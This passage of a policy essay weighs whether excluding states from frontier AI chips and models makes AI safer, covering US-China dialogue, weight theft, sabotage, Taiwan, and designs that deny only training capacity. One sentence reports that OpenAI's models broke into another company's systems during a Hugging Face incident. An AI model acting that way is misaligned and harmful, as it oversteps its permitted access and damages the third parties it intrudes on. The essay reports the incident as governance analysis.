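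Contacts between China and the West have continued all the same. The United States and China launched an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher jointly led the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which appeared in November. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and several European organisations.

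The official dialogue also has problems that have little to do with chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* explains that no American agency is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy over their risks, and that China has a similar problem. Exclusion therefore seems to strain cooperation without ending it. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, sees the dialogue as a way out, for both governments, of a contest that includes American controls on who may use which models.

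### Theft, sabotage and Taiwan

A state that cannot buy or rent a frontier model has more reason to steal one. Exclusion adds to an existing motive, since intelligence agencies would try to steal frontier models even from a country that sold them freely. The companies that would hold the club's models are not well prepared to prevent theft. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments, which found that they did worst at securing model weights. If the club withholds its models without protecting them, the outsiders most willing to steal may get them anyway.

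Sabotage is more dangerous, because the victim may retaliate. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which states hold back AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They think this would slow development but rate the risk of war as high. Such a balance would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing. Exclusion would drive projects into hiding, making it more likely that a government strikes because of a mistaken guess.

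The most serious possibility is a war over Taiwan. If China could buy TSMC's best AI chips, it would lose them in a war that stopped the factories. Withholding the chips gives China less to lose from such a war, while the United States still depends on the factories. A Chinese government that expected to fall further behind each year might also prefer to act early. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a zero-sum race raises the risk of conflict between the two countries, possibly over Taiwan.

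AI chips probably would not determine whether China attacks Taiwan. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, and China still buys many less advanced chips from there. It also could not expect to capture a working chip supply, because TSMC's factories need foreign machines, parts and software. A war would also do enormous damage elsewhere. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* predicts that a conflict disrupting Taiwan's factories would cause shortages in virtually every sector of the American economy.

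Nobody can measure how much chip denial adds to the risk of war, but a war would cost so much that even a small increase matters. If a war would cost the world $10 trillion, raising its annual probability by 1 percentage point would add $100 billion a year in expected costs. Conditional denial should be less likely than an embargo to lead to war. If China could get chips by signing an agreement, a war would destroy a supply that it might still obtain peacefully.

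### The cost to states with no frontier programme

Most states could not build a dangerous frontier model in the near future, but exclusion would still deprive them of ordinary uses of AI, such as translation, medical diagnosis and software. A climate club has some reason to penalise these states because they emit greenhouse gases. It is harder to justify penalising a country's hospitals for its government's failure to sign an agreement about training runs that nobody there can afford.

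These states also have few alternatives. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Many poorer countries therefore rely on small open-weight models that run on ordinary computers. When the 2026 safety report appeared, India's technology minister called for "fair access to compute and data", according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

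The MIRI draft could affect much more than AI. Members would need authorisation to sell outsiders any computer chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. Unlike sales of AI chips, these sales would not be presumed refused, but outsiders would have no guarantee of approval.

A club can reply that these states are free to join and would give up almost nothing. That is a good answer if they only have to sign, but a weaker one if they must first prove that they can regulate AI, as Belfield proposes. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents or for controlling how organisations deploy risky systems. A certification rule could therefore shut out a government that poses no danger, just because it lacks trained officials. The club could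 avoid this by paying for training, or by requiring only a simple declaration from states with no large clusters.

### Withholding only the capacity to train

A club could also deny outsiders the means to train powerful models but let them use existing ones. Several proposals include parts of this design.

Scher and colleagues note that training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. A supplier could therefore link chips with slow cables, which would let a country run a translation service but not train a large model. Belfield would leave small-scale compute unregulated. Chatham House recommends layered controls, including limits on training compute, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what people may ask a model to do and at what scale.

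Gomes proposes building the controls into the chips. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, and chips would have to undergo regular compliance checks. A chip that missed a check would lose some functions instead of shutting down at once.

| Design | What the outsider keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips under monitoring | Cloud computing for permitted uses | The club could cut off access or see sensitive work |
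| Chips with slow connections | Existing models, run at home | New methods may train models over slow connections |
| Small clusters without monitoring | Research and small services | Small clusters become more capable as methods improve |
| Chips that report their use | Most ordinary training and use | Older chips lack the feature, and a state might defeat it |

Allowing everyday use was easier to defend in 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that using existing models added little danger because the models were not capable enough. The Hugging Face incident makes that argument less convincing, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems as a result of being run, not from further training. A club might therefore have to withhold the most dangerous cyber tools even from states it gives ordinary models to.

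Narrower denial also gives outsiders less reason to join. In the earlier example, a small importer lost 10 under full denial and 1 by joining. If everyday uses make up 80 percent of its loss from denial, it would still lose 2 under a penalty that spares them, so it would join. The middle power lost 20 under full denial and 14 by joining, including the value of its own programme. If everyday uses make up half its loss from denial, it would lose only 10 under the narrower penalty, so it would stay out. A club could therefore treat small importers more gently and still recruit them, but it may have to choose between treating a middle power fairly and pressing it to join.

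### When each side is right

The case for exclusion depends heavily on when dangerous AI will arrive. In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued that many decisions about chip exports depend on whether AI is about to accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* uses their argument to defend looser controls if superintelligence is far away. But Sullivan opposed looser controls, saying, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

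Exclusion brings its benefits early and many of its drawbacks late. An outsider loses compute within a few years, while a rival chip industry closed to inspectors may take a decade to build. If superintelligence is three years away and needs enormous clusters, exclusion could prevent an outsider from building it first, and the rival industry would come too late to matter. But if the danger is 15 years away, or comes from models that run on a few dozen chips, the agreement's members would have given up their ability to monitor the outsider's work for a lead that had since disappeared.

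The case for exclusion also depends on members using the extra time well. If they limit their own developers, protect their models from theft and offer outsiders achievable terms for joining, exclusion can reduce the danger even while a rival refuses to join. If members race one another and the rival can never qualify, the critics are probably right, because the rival has a strong incentive to hide its work and members' own accidents remain just as likely.

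Whether exclusion makes AI safer may depend on which input is withheld. Withholding lithography machines delays an outsider for years and gives up little information about its work, but cutting off cloud access ends the arrangement in which that work is easiest to monitor. The American rule of November 2026 limits how much computing Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres, where a provider could check on them, and gives them no way to regain access by accepting inspections. Letting them keep renting if they agreed to monitoring would make more sense for safety.
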